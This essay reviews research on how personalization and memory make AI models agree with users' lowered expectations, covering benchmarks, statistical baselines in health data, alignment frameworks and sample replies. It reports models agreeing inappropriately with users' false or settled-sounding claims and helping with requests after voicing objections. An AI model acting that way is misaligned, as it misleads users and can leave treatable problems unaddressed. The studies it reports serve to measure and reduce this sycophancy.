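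An assistant should normally accept it when the wheelchair user says that their life is going well. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They wrote 3,298 test messages for 953 synthetic people and gave them to 14 models, each time with different background material. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed compared with no background.

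| Material before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| A long technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

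A profile had its largest effect when placed directly before the message, roughly where an assistant would put it at the start of a new chat. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, so the models did not generally become more careful about a profile's influence when the stakes were higher.

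The user's manner made a larger difference than the profile. When models had no background on the user, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. This is worrying for people who have lived with a problem for a long time. A user who says "That's just how my body is" sounds as if the matter is settled, but may never have been offered treatment.

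The models' training may encourage this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rubrics for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. One rubric, for focusing on the user, rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". That is a good way to discuss the wheelchair user's happiness with them, but a poor way to respond if the woman says that nobody can treat her pain. The researchers picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained a small model with each rubric, then with its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics and 36.9% with their opposites. The gap is modest, given that the researchers had looked for the worst cases.

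Some claims about a person's own life cannot be checked from outside, so for their test of inappropriate agreement, the researchers labeled each of these claims in advance as grounded or distorted. An assistant talking to the woman or the wheelchair user has to make that distinction without labels, often using a profile built from the same person's remarks.

### A test that found no increase

The results look different in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), a study of nine models. One part of the study used 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy, and the user named a wrong answer and claimed to believe it strongly. In one condition, the model also received a description of the user, including age, income, education and personality.

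The user's claim lowered accuracy on the philosophy questions by an average of 14 percentage points without the description and 15 with it. But the description did not systematically make models more likely to adopt the wrong answer. On philosophy, it made no significant difference for eight of the nine models. On law, one model, Mistral Small, became significantly less sycophantic with the description, and its sycophancy rate fell from 67.8% to 57.2%.

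Three differences in design could explain why this test and the others disagree. First, Kelley and Riedl chose the descriptions at random, so a description usually had nothing to do with the user's mistaken belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found little change when they used someone else's profile. Second, both conditions gave the model the wrong answer, so the description could add little, whereas in MIST the notes introduced a belief that the question didn't mention. Third, the questions had definite answers, which the models had to give as a single letter. GPT-5.2 was fairly resistant to misleading notes on that kind of question in MIST too.

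The findings are compatible. Telling a model that a user is a 50-year-old retired teacher doesn't seem to make it worse at law, but a note containing the user's mistake, or a profile closely tied to what the user is saying, can make it worse at questions that call for judgment.

Kelley and Riedl also found a case in which personal details helped. They gave models questions that people had posted online when seeking advice, again with and without a random description. A language model then judged which of the two answers more readily accepted the way the person had framed the problem. It chose the personalized answer only 26.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the description had made no difference. Models given a description were therefore more likely to question the person's assumptions, and they did so with more sympathy and hedging. An assistant given the woman's history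 might similarly ask whether the real problem was her schedule or her pain.

The same paper comes closest in this research to testing lowered expectations. Its GoalPref-Bench has 250 scenarios in which a person has a long-term goal but would prefer something easier now, such as buying an expensive item while trying to stick to a budget. In simulated conversations, the person objected to the assistant's advice for ten rounds, and the assistant increasingly gave in to the immediate preference. Including a description of the person did not significantly change this, but the assistant gave in significantly more when the person argued from their own life and feelings.

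Persistence therefore mattered even when the assistant knew nothing about the person. In a five-day study of 992 people, Google DeepMind similarly attributed several changes more to repeated use than to personalization. If so, turning off memory would not remove every risk of a long relationship with an assistant.

Unlike the woman, the people in GoalPref-Bench still want the better outcome. The researchers also told the assistant what the long-term goal was and why it mattered. Someone who has lowered their expectations may have no such goal to record. The woman hasn't told her assistant that she wants to be free of pain, because she doesn't think it is possible.

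None of these tests of memory and agreement involved people who had come to expect less because of illness or poverty. Researchers could test this directly by giving an assistant one of three notes about a user who spends two days a month in bed: one that mentions only the two days, one that adds "she says this is normal for her", and one that adds "this is normal". They could then ask the assistant to plan a work trip for her and count how often it mentions that treatment might help. If it did so less often with the second note than with the first, her expectation would be making the advice worse. Any further drop with the third note would show how much more harm comes from recording her view as fact.

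### Why a saved note gets too much weight

A human assistant who knew about the woman's pain would not bring it up when she asked for a cake recipe. Models with memory are worse at leaving such details out. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,700 questions based on long dialogues involving 20 people. It checked answers for irrelevant personal details, repetition, and agreement with false or one-sided claims. Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

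Part of that drop was unavoidable, because a model with no memory is unlikely to mention a user's hobbies at the wrong moment. The results on false claims are more informative. When users made factual mistakes related to their own interests, GPT-4o Mini's score for resisting those mistakes was 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 45 with it.

The researchers suggest two causes. First, memory systems retrieve too much. They usually returned some notes even when a question had nothing to do with the user's past, perhaps because their designers worry more about missing something useful than about including something irrelevant. Second, models rely too heavily on those notes. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. After adjusting for length, Hu and colleagues found that models gave the notes more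 than twice as much attention as the user's question.

Attention is only a rough guide to what causes an answer, so the second explanation is less certain than the first. But it fits the results from MIST, in which a note of a few dozen words had more influence than the conversation it came from. A note is short and definite, and the fact that it was selected implies that it is relevant.

Questions that resembled the user's notes but weren't about the user caused the most trouble. Suppose the woman asks whether her 14-year-old niece should see a doctor about severe period pain. The system would easily retrieve the woman's own note because it closely matches the question. If the assistant then said that such pain can be normal and suggested the heat pads the woman uses, it would pass her expectation on to a girl who might still avoid years of untreated pain.

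Hu and colleagues tried several ways of filtering or condensing the notes before the model used them. The methods that most reduced misuse often made the assistant worse at remembering what it should, so misuse will be difficult to remove without losing some of the benefit of memory.

### When the profile supplies the low expectation

An assistant can also make its advice less ambitious even when the user has not expressed a modest goal. Suppose the student asks, "Which universities are good for biology?" and sets no limit on price or distance. The assistant has a note that the family has little money, or can see a small bank balance, so it lists three cheap colleges nearby. It has inferred the student's ambitions from their circumstances.

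This fault differs from sycophancy because there is no opinion for the assistant to agree with. It may also be harder for the user to notice. A student who asked for cheap colleges knows that the list leaves others out, but one who asked for good colleges and got the same list may conclude that these are the good ones. The assistant will then have created a low expectation that the student did not have before.

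The memories that assistants store about users already contain the material for such mistakes, as the note about the disconnected electricity shows. Even a little of it may change an answer. Kelley and Riedl had a model defend a position in a debate and gave it only a sentence or two about the other person's age, gender, education, employment and economic position. When that person disagreed, a judge rated the model's reply as more open and less confident than its usual reply in 83.5% of cases. An unrelated passage about Washington, DC, had no such effect. The researchers averaged the results over all kinds of people, so the experiment doesn't show that poorer people got worse answers.

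To find that out, researchers have to ask the same question for people who differ only in background and compare the answers. Such audits have covered university recommendations, explanations for people with different incomes, and financial advice for people of different castes, with mixed results.

Such audits are hard to interpret even when their results are clear, because a difference between two answers may be good or bad. Suppose a rich student and a poor student both ask where to study biology. One assistant might give them the same list of universities but add the grants available at each one for the poor student. Another might cut the poor student's list to colleges with low fees. An audit that measured only how far the answers differed might score both assistants equally. A better measure would be whether the poor student lost any option they could have taken.

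Hiding people's circumstances from the model, so that everyone gets the same advice, also has dangers. *Safe for Whom?*, a 2025 study of advice on health and money, compared safety ratings from evaluators who knew the user's circumstances with ratings from evaluators who did not. Those who didn't know rated the same answers as safer, and so missed risks to the most vulnerable users.

This could happen with the student. "Accept the offer now and sort out the funding over the summer" is reasonable advice for someone whose parents can cover a shortfall, but a student without that support could lose a deposit and perhaps the place. An assistant that knew nothing about the family's finances could not warn them, and an evaluator without that information would see no reason to mark the answer down.

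## Combining a person's history with population data

An assistant that has a user's past symptom scores can combine them with a population average. Statisticians often do this by partial pooling, which relies mostly on the average when there are few personal records and moves toward the person's own history as records accumulate. Partial pooling is a sensible way to predict someone's next score. But if the person was already ill when the records began, it is a bad way to estimate what is healthy for them, and it gets worse with more records because they pull the estimate toward the person's scores while ill.

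### How partial pooling works

The method estimates a person's usual score with two formulas:

estimate = w × personal mean + (1 − w) × population mean

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

- τ² (tau squared) is the variance between people, or how much their usual scores differ from one another.
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance within a person, or how much one person's scores scatter around their own usual level.
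- n is the number of observations of that person.

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when people differ a lot, because the average is then a poor guide to any one of them. If each person's own scores vary a lot, w is lower because a few records could be misleading. The formula divides σ² by n because random ups and downs cancel out over many records.

Suppose people in a mostly healthy population rate their worst pain each month from 0 to 10, and the mean is 2. Let τ² be 1 and σ² be 4. The woman with period pain has scored 6 every month and has never had treatment.

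After four months, σ²/n is 4/4 = 1, so w is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Her estimated baseline is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. After 36 months, σ²/n is about 0.11 and w is 0.9, so the estimate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6.

The estimate also affects which new scores look unusual. Her next score should fall within the estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ² + (1 − w) × τ²) 95% of the time. The table shows how the upper limit of this range rises.

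| Monthly records | Weight on her own mean | Estimated baseline | Highest score that passes as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 9.6 |

An assistant with no records of her would flag a score of 7, but after three years of records it would ignore a 9. By then the lower limit would have risen to 1.6, so the assistant would instead flag a score of 1 from a good month.

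### Why more records don't help

More data usually improves an estimate by reducing noise, the random part of each score, but it doesn't remove bias, an error that pushes every score the same way. Suppose the woman would score 2 if she were well, and her illness adds 4. Averaging 36 months removes the effect of unusually good and bad months, but the added 4 is in all of them. The combined estimate is 2 points above her healthy level after four records and 3.6 points above it after 36.

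For some purposes, 5.6 is the better number. If she asks how much to plan for next month, the assistant should expect her to score about 6 again. But it should not treat that forecast as a description of how she would be without the illness.

The same thing can happen within weeks when software uses only recent data. *AskWearables* (2026) describes a system that prepares data from watches and other devices for AI agents. Its personal baseline is the median of the last 28 valid days, with a minimum of 14. If a lasting illness reduces someone's daily steps, most days in that window are ill days by day 15, so the median is a step count from the illness. After 28 days, the window contains no healthy days. The baseline also restarts when the user changes device, so someone who buys a new watch while ill starts with a baseline calculated only from ill days.

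How often the software takes measurements also matters. The woman's two days in bed each month would stand out against her median daily step count, because most of her days are ordinary. A monthly pain score would miss them, because every month includes them and so no month looks unusual.

### When the population range misses a change

Assistants should still take personal history into account. A population reference range usually covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people, and it can be far wider than any one person's range. American Scientist's *Redefining Normal* (2025) gives the example of white blood cell counts. The population range is 4 to 11 billion per liter, but one person may stay between 4.5 and 7 and another between 7.5 and 10. If the first person's count rose to 9, a doctor who checked only the population range would see nothing wrong.

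Laboratories use the index of individuality to judge how serious this problem is for a given test. It is the variation within a person divided by the variation between people, or σ/τ in the notation above. According to *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, population ranges are less useful when the index is below 1.4, and especially when it is below 0.6. (Some veterinary laboratories divide the other way round, as *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* warns, so a high number there means what a low one means here.)

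The index also determines how fast partial pooling shifts weight to personal history, because the formula for w simplifies to n/(n + index²). In the pain example the index is 2, so it takes four records for her history to count as much as the population mean. With an index of 0.6, a single record gets 74% of the weight. So when a measurement is one for which personal baselines are most useful, a baseline taken during illness also needs the fewest records to outweigh the population mean.

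Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, examined 20 years of blood counts from patients at a Boston hospital system. Variation within a patient was 30% to 70% as large as variation between patients. Departures from a patient's own level also seemed to be linked to the risk of death. They compared patients' usual white cell counts from 2002–2006 with their worst result in 2007. Death within a year was most common among people whose count was usually high and was now low (6.9%), followed by those whose count was usually low and was now high (4.5%).

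But a stable personal level can also be a bad sign. American Scientist reports that people with high usual white cell counts were nearly twice as likely to die as similar people with low ones. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that what is constant for a person is healthy for them.

To decide whether two results from the same person really differ, laboratories use the reference change value:

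reference change value = √2 × 1.96 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the imprecision of the test and CV_I is the normal variation within a person, both as percentages. For creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work less well, one Norwegian laboratory reports values of 3.0% and 4.4%, which give a reference change value of about 15%. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 mg/dL is 19%, so it probably reflects a real change, although both results are ordinary for a healthy adult.

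This method detects sudden changes. If creatinine rose by 5% at every test, each comparison with the previous result would pass, even though the level would have risen 22% after four tests. The method would never flag the woman's pain, because her score is 6 every time.

### Baselines taken in health

The creatinine figures come from *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (Røys, Viste and colleagues, 2025), which applies partial pooling to nine blood tests. The method compares a patient's first result with the population range, and later results with a range that gradually centers on that patient. A single earlier result gets 92% of the weight for creatinine but 43% for cortisol, a hormone that varies more within each person.

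Thirty healthy volunteers gave weekly samples for ten weeks to test the method. The personal ranges were narrower than the population ranges, but for most tests they flagged fewer results or about as many. For albumin, a blood protein, the share of flagged results fell from 4.7% to 0.3%. Because the volunteers were healthy, this shows that personal ranges can avoid false alarms, but not that they catch disease.

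The method also assumes that everyone's results vary equally around their own level. When the researchers took their estimates of variation from the volunteers themselves, the ranges flagged 16.4% of cortisol results instead of the intended 5%, probably because some people's cortisol fluctuates much more than others'. Pain scores may well have the same problem.

Røys and colleagues warn that laboratories must choose baseline samples carefully, since results taken during illness would distort the personal range. Coskun (2024), in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*, says the samples should be taken when the person is medically in a steady state. That condition isn't strict enough for the woman, whose pain has been steady since she was 13.

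An example of what goes wrong comes from kidney medicine. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, so they need to know the patient's level before the illness. *Real-world Health Data and Precision for the Diagnosis of Acute Kidney Injury* cites research in which using the hospital admission result as the baseline, instead of a known earlier result, cut the number of reported cases by nearly 50%. This is probably because many patients arrived with injured kidneys that then recovered, so their creatinine never rose above the admission level.

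Patients often have no earlier result. *The comparison of the commonly used surrogates for baseline renal function* describes two recommendations for such cases. One assumes the same kidney function for all of these patients, which sets w to 0 in partial pooling and can misclassify those whose kidneys never worked at that level. The other uses the admission result, which sets w to 1 and treats kidney function during the illness as the baseline.

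An assistant helping the woman also lacks a healthy record, but it can check whether her baseline is unusual for the population. Coskun suggests using the population range in roughly this way, because an illness without obvious symptoms can shift a personal range. In the invented example, people's usual scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If those scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 6,000 has a baseline of 5.6 or higher. With only four records, the estimated baseline is 4, and about one person in 44 has a baseline that high or higher. A longer history therefore strengthens the warning if the assistant checks the baseline as well as the latest score.

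Designers of health assistants may leave this check out. *Personal Care Utility* (2026) proposes a design that measures a user's state against their own baseline "rather than a population norm". Its example is a fasting glucose of 115 mg/dL in someone who usually has 90. The design would detect that change, but it would detect none in a user whose glucose had been 115 for years, although doctors commonly count that level as prediabetes.

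### When to raise a concern

Knowing that her baseline is unusual doesn't settle whether the assistant should mention it. Doctors make a similar decision when they suspect a disease but aren't sure. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain a rule from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, which is to treat when the probability of disease is above

1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

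B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is a 10% probability of disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because waiting can be fatal, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

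Mentioning a possible problem is much less harmful than either treatment, so the threshold for it should be low. A simpler rule is enough for an assistant: raise the concern when

p × B > C

Here p is the chance of a treatable problem, B is the expected benefit of mentioning the problem if it exists, and C is the downside of mentioning it, including the user's annoyance and any needless worry or appointments.

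Suppose there is a 50% chance that the woman has a problem that treatment would relieve. Relief would be worth 100 points to her, and a single mention has a 20% chance of leading to it, so B is 20. The downside of mentioning it is 2 points. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which is greater than 2, so the assistant should speak.

She reads about the treatments, asks about side effects, and decides that she would rather live with the pain. The chance that she has a treatable problem is still 50%, but repeating the point next month would give her no new information and has perhaps a 1% chance of leading to treatment she would be glad of. A reminder would also do more harm now, because it would show that the assistant hadn't accepted her answer, and she might stop telling it about her pain.

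| Situation | p | B | p × B | C | Raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| A month after an informed refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | No |
| A treatment without those side effects appears | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

The refusal has this effect only if it is informed. If she had said, "Leave it, nothing works for period pain", she would still lack the information that makes B large.

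A biased baseline can keep the assistant from raising the issue even once. If it estimated p from how unusual a 6 is for her, it might put p at 5%. Then p × B is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is less than 2, so the assistant stays silent for as long as her pain stays the same.

These costs and benefits should reflect the user's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. A patient who gives the harms of treatment twice as much weight needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. Similarly, the wheelchair user has told the assistant that C is high for any mention of cures.

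Repetition may also make other warnings less effective. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* found that each additional message per week reduced health workers' odds of remembering a message's content by 41.2%. For someone with a 50% chance of remembering, that would mean a drop to about 37%. The study covered professionals receiving public health notices, so the figure may not apply to assistants. But a user who has learned to skip the monthly remark about her pain could also skip a new warning about something else.

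### Choosing the population and judging the harm

Neither formula determines which population to use. If the assistant compares the woman with everyone in the example, her estimated baseline after four records is 4. If it compares her with female relatives who have the same untreated disease and also average 6, the estimate is 6, and the check on her baseline detects nothing unusual.

Comparing people with others like them often makes sense. *Extended Roles in Healthcare Delivery* explains that laboratories usually judge ethnic minorities' results by ranges derived from the majority, which can make healthy people look ill and ill people look healthy. But a narrower comparison can hide a disadvantage that the whole group shares. Matching people on age is reasonable because age affects what a healthy result looks like, but matching them on income could make the effects of poor access to doctors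 look normal.

Designers of systems that learn preferences face the same choice. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) have a language model guess a new user's preferences from a description that can include income, then update the guess as the user makes choices. On seven datasets covering travel, cars, beer and credit cards, predictions made this way before the user's first choice were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those made with no information. If a system like this advised the student, it could begin by assuming that poor students want cheap colleges. But on most of the datasets, a guess based only on the type of decision was almost as good as one that used personal details, so leaving out income might reduce accuracy only slightly.

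Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, instead learn the starting point from earlier users' choices. They tested this on simulated students choosing between tutoring styles, and it worked well. But if the method were used for college advice, the choices of earlier students who had never heard of grants would influence what the next student saw first.

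The formulas also can't determine whether an unusual result is harmful. A resting heart rate of 48 is a healthy adaptation in an endurance runner but a reason for tests in an inactive 60-year-old, as *Is It You or Your Environment?* (2026) points out. By definition, 2.5% of healthy people are above the upper limit of a standard reference range. Doctors therefore use separate decision limits for diagnosis, such as a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL for diabetes. Coskun says these limits must come from data on patients.

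Even good data on patients wouldn't settle the wheelchair user's case, because people disagree about whether being unable to walk is a harm in itself. Whoever sets B has to take a position on that and can't use the arithmetic to check whether it is right.

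## What an assistant should do with a lowered expectation

An assistant that suspects a user has a lowered expectation needs a standard to judge it by, and then has to decide what to say. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, have proposed several standards. They were mostly considering preferences in general, so much of what follows about the four users is inference.

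### Following the individual user

Developers usually train language models on the choices of many people who compare pairs of answers. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that this method serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of the people making the comparisons like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea wants models to learn what each person prefers.

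This argument is good in the wheelchair user's case. An assistant that had learned this user's preferences would talk about trains and taps, regardless of what most people imagine about life in a wheelchair.

Some critics say that ordinary models are good enough because users are satisfied with them. Gârbacea replies that these users may not realize how much better a personalized model could be, since they have nothing to compare theirs with. The woman with period pain has nothing to compare her pain with either, so by the same reasoning, her acceptance of it is weak evidence that she is better off without treatment. Gârbacea does recognize the related danger that an assistant could make people so comfortable with their current values that they never consider alternatives.

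Gârbacea would therefore let models adapt freely to a user's taste in tone, format and detail, but require safeguards for value-laden topics and vulnerable people. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information would stay the same for everyone. Under these rules, an assistant could not agree with the woman that period pain is untreatable. The rules don't cover whether it should mention treatment when she has only asked about a trip.

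Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, also favor personalization within limits. They expect a personalized model to be more useful and to give people more control, but they do not assume that it will produce results people would endorse on reflection. They compare such a model to a made-to-measure suit. A suit measured on a stooping customer will fit the stoop, and a personalized model may similarly fit expectations lowered by deprivation or illness.

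Kirk and colleagues suggest setting the limits according to risk. This is hard to apply to lowered expectations because the requests look harmless. Nobody would write a safety rule against planning a trip around two days in bed or listing cheap colleges.

### Facts, honesty and the role of an assistant

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, start from standards instead of preferences. They want an assistant to aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Users' preferences can shape anything the assistant does, as long as it meets these standards.

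Their best argument is that if developers rewarded an assistant only for good outcomes, it might learn to lie for a good cause. It might exaggerate how well a treatment works, for example, because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan describe sycophancy and paternalism as mirror images, since a sycophantic assistant deceives people to win approval and a paternalistic one deceives them to improve their lives. They rule out both, so the assistant could not promise the depressed user that the treatment will work, or frighten the woman into seeing a doctor by telling her that she probably has endometriosis. It could still choose what to emphasize and when, as an honest doctor does.

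Critics say such a floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan answer that each standard has a test other than popularity, such as checking a factual claim against reality. This is convincing for the claim that period pain is often treatable, but less so for competence, because somebody has to choose the outcome to measure. They say the user's goal settles this. But the woman's goal is a trip with no meetings on her bad days, so an assistant that arranges one has succeeded by that measure, even if she goes untreated for years.

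In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write that an assistant can often follow the preferences a person would have with better information. (This is not the Tan who interviewed patients with anorexia.) But if someone's preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the assistant can't choose between them on that basis.

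They think general-purpose assistants should follow the ideal of a good assistant, which admits that it may not know what someone values. It does not carry a preference from one setting into another without good reason, since a student who wants the cheapest phone may not want the cheapest education. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also recognizes that people's values can matter more than their immediate requests.

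People disagree about what a good assistant would do, though. One user wants a secretary who books the train without comment, and another wants a friend who would mention the pain. Tan and colleagues accept that society will have to settle such questions collectively. In the meantime, developers make many of these decisions when they choose the principles they train models on. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles and then learns from the revisions. A principle that only requires the model to be helpful and respect autonomy could support either approach, so developers would need to state when an assistant should mention a problem the user hasn't asked about.

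### How far an assistant may change what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should set limits on that influence. They propose five:

- The assistant should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals and deeper values.
- The person should be able to endorse the results when looking back.
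- The assistant should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make the beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should preserve their options.

The third limit compares a person's expected preferences with the assistant to their expected preferences under some baseline. In simplified notation:

gap at time t = distance(preferences with the assistant, preferences under the baseline)

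The gap must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a total budget.

Whether a true and useful sentence counts as too much influence depends on the baseline. Suppose the student has a 10% chance of preferring a distant college if the assistant says nothing about grants, and a 60% chance after hearing about them. If the baseline is an assistant that says nothing, the gap is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the assistant could not mention grants if the maximum gap allowed is 0.2. If the baseline is a good school adviser who would have mentioned them anyway, the gap is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the assistant could mention them.

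Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, and suggest it could be a human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination. Their fourth limit would support telling the student about grants, and they mention their own earlier finding that students' educational preferences changed when someone corrected their mistaken beliefs about learning. But the framework has no rule for cases where two limits conflict.

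The test of looking back has a problem too. After ten more years of planning around her pain, the woman might sincerely endorse the arrangement because she still has no experience of life without it.

### Reasoning with the user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers what a personalized adviser should do when a user's stated aims and behavior conflict. In Lang's design, the adviser keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become. Suppose a vegetarian starts eating meat and says vegetarianism no longer matters to them. They may have changed their mind, they may be making excuses for a lapse, or the adviser may have misunderstood them from the start. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between the old and new values the Anchoring Problem.

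Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the user and the adviser both give reasons and can both question them. The adviser asks for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. If the evidence stays unclear, the adviser leaves its models of the user unchanged but does not veto the user's decision.

This method suits the depressed user in one respect, because there is an earlier view to discuss. But explaining oneself takes energy that a depressed person may not have, and adults with decision-making capacity do not have to justify stopping a treatment. Lang leaves for future work those users who have little self-insight or little capacity for long discussion. The method is also less useful to the woman. She has never said that she hopes to be free of pain, so an adviser that looked for conflict between her aims and her behavior would find none.

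Khader's method for development workers, deliberative perfectionism, fits her better because it doesn't require the person to have stated a higher aim. Perfectionism here is the view that some ways of living are better for people than others and that institutions may promote the better ones. The method is deliberative because the people affected help decide what counts as living well and what should change.

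On this approach, a worker who thinks a preference conflicts with someone's basic flourishing has only a suspicion. The worker assumes that people generally want to flourish, looks for obstacles in their circumstances, and talks with them about why they live as they do. Suppose women in a village turn down places on a free training course. A worker who asks why, instead of blaming low ambition and giving talks on the value of education, might learn that nobody else can look after the children. The women and the worker could then plan a course with childcare.

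An assistant can use most of this approach. It can assume the woman would like to be well, ask what has kept her from seeing a doctor, and help with whatever obstacle she describes. If appointments cost her a day's pay, it could look for a clinic that offers evening or telephone appointments. If a doctor once dismissed her, it could help her write down how many days she spends in bed.

An assistant can't do everything a development worker can. Deliberation often takes place in groups, where people may discover that something they thought was inevitable isn't, but an assistant usually talks to one person alone. It also can't open a clinic or raise anyone's wages. The company behind it may profit when people use it more, so users have reason to ask whose idea of a good life it promotes.

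### Six possible replies

The table lists the replies these approaches allow, roughly from least to most intrusive, with invented examples for the student who asks for the cheapest nearby college.

| Reply | What the student might read |
|---|---|
| Comply | "Here are the five cheapest colleges within 20 miles." |
| Add a fact | "Listed prices leave out grants, so a college with a higher price can cost you less." |
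| Ask a question | "Is price the main thing, or do you also want to stay near home?" |
| Show a wider option | "I've put two colleges further away below your list, with rent included." |
| Recommend | "I'd find out what grants you can get before ruling anything out." |
| Decline | "I won't rank colleges by price alone." |

The order is approximate. Asking a question can be more intrusive than stating a fact because the user has to reveal something to answer. Declining comes last because it withholds help the user asked for, and here it would be absurd.

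The assistant should normally do what the user asked, then add the mildest reply that supplies what the user seems to lack. It can correct a false belief with a fact, ask why the user wants something if the reason is unclear, or show more options if the user has seen only some of them. It needs a stronger reason to make a recommendation, such as the user clearly meeting a threshold set by experts. It can reasonably decline when the request involves serious danger or deceiving someone else. Before adding anything, the assistant should weigh the likely benefit against the annoyance and worry it could cause.

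### Replies to the four users

The woman needs her trip planned, and she may also need to know that her pain warrants medical attention. The assistant could write, "I've kept the 14th and 15th free. Pain that puts you in bed for two days a month is a good reason to see a doctor, and treatment helps many people. I can help you prepare for an appointment if you'd like." This reply does what she asked and adds a fact and an offer of help, without suggesting that she has a particular disease.

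If she says that nothing works for period pain, the assistant can briefly tell her about the main kinds of treatment. If she has already tried three of them and prefers the pain, it should go back to planning the trip. If she ignores the offer, her view is still unclear, so the assistant could offer once more when the subject next comes up naturally, for instance when she asks about the job with twelve-hour shifts.

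The assistant should first give the list of cheap nearby colleges the student asked for. It can then add, "Some colleges further away may cost you less after grants. Do you want me to compare the full cost, including rent and travel?" If the student wants to stay near a younger brother, the assistant has a reason to stop suggesting distant colleges. If the student says, "People like me don't get grants," the assistant can check the eligibility rules, which is more useful than encouragement.

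The wheelchair user usually needs only a good answer to their question. If they ask about the train, the assistant can say, "The 9:40 has a wheelchair space, and both stations are step-free." If they ask about the tap, it should just give advice about the tap. If they mention that their shoulders ache after a day of pushing, the assistant could add, "It may be worth asking a wheelchair clinic to check how your chair fits." This advice respects their request not to bring up cures. If they later ask about research on their condition, the assistant should answer fully, because they only asked it not to raise the subject itself.

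The depressed user may need several kinds of reply at once. The assistant could write, "In April you said you chose this treatment because it had got you back to work. Has it stopped helping, or has it become too hard to keep up? Please talk to the person who prescribes it before you stop, because stopping some treatments suddenly can make you ill." The question lets the user say whether anything has changed since April.

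If the user answers that the nausea is unbearable, the assistant can help them ask the clinic about alternatives. If they write that nothing will ever help, or mention wanting to die, finding urgent human help matters more than deciding which of their wishes is authentic. If they calmly repeat that they want to stop, the assistant can help them tell the clinic. It should decline to plan how to stop a drug suddenly when that is dangerous, or to write a message falsely telling the clinic that they are still taking it.

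### Sympathy followed by compliance

A model can object to a request in one sentence and fulfill it in the next. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested this with three models and three scripts. Each script begins with a 30-year-old user who has had a terrible day and is treated as past their prime. In the final message, the user asks which luxury item would impress people, where to meet someone famous to date, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and surgery. Lee ran each script 100 times on each model, for a total of 900 sessions.

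Lee recorded whether the model told the user that what they wanted would not resolve their distress, and whether it helped them get it anyway or endorsed it as a source of status.

| Model | Redirected the distress | Helped with or endorsed the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

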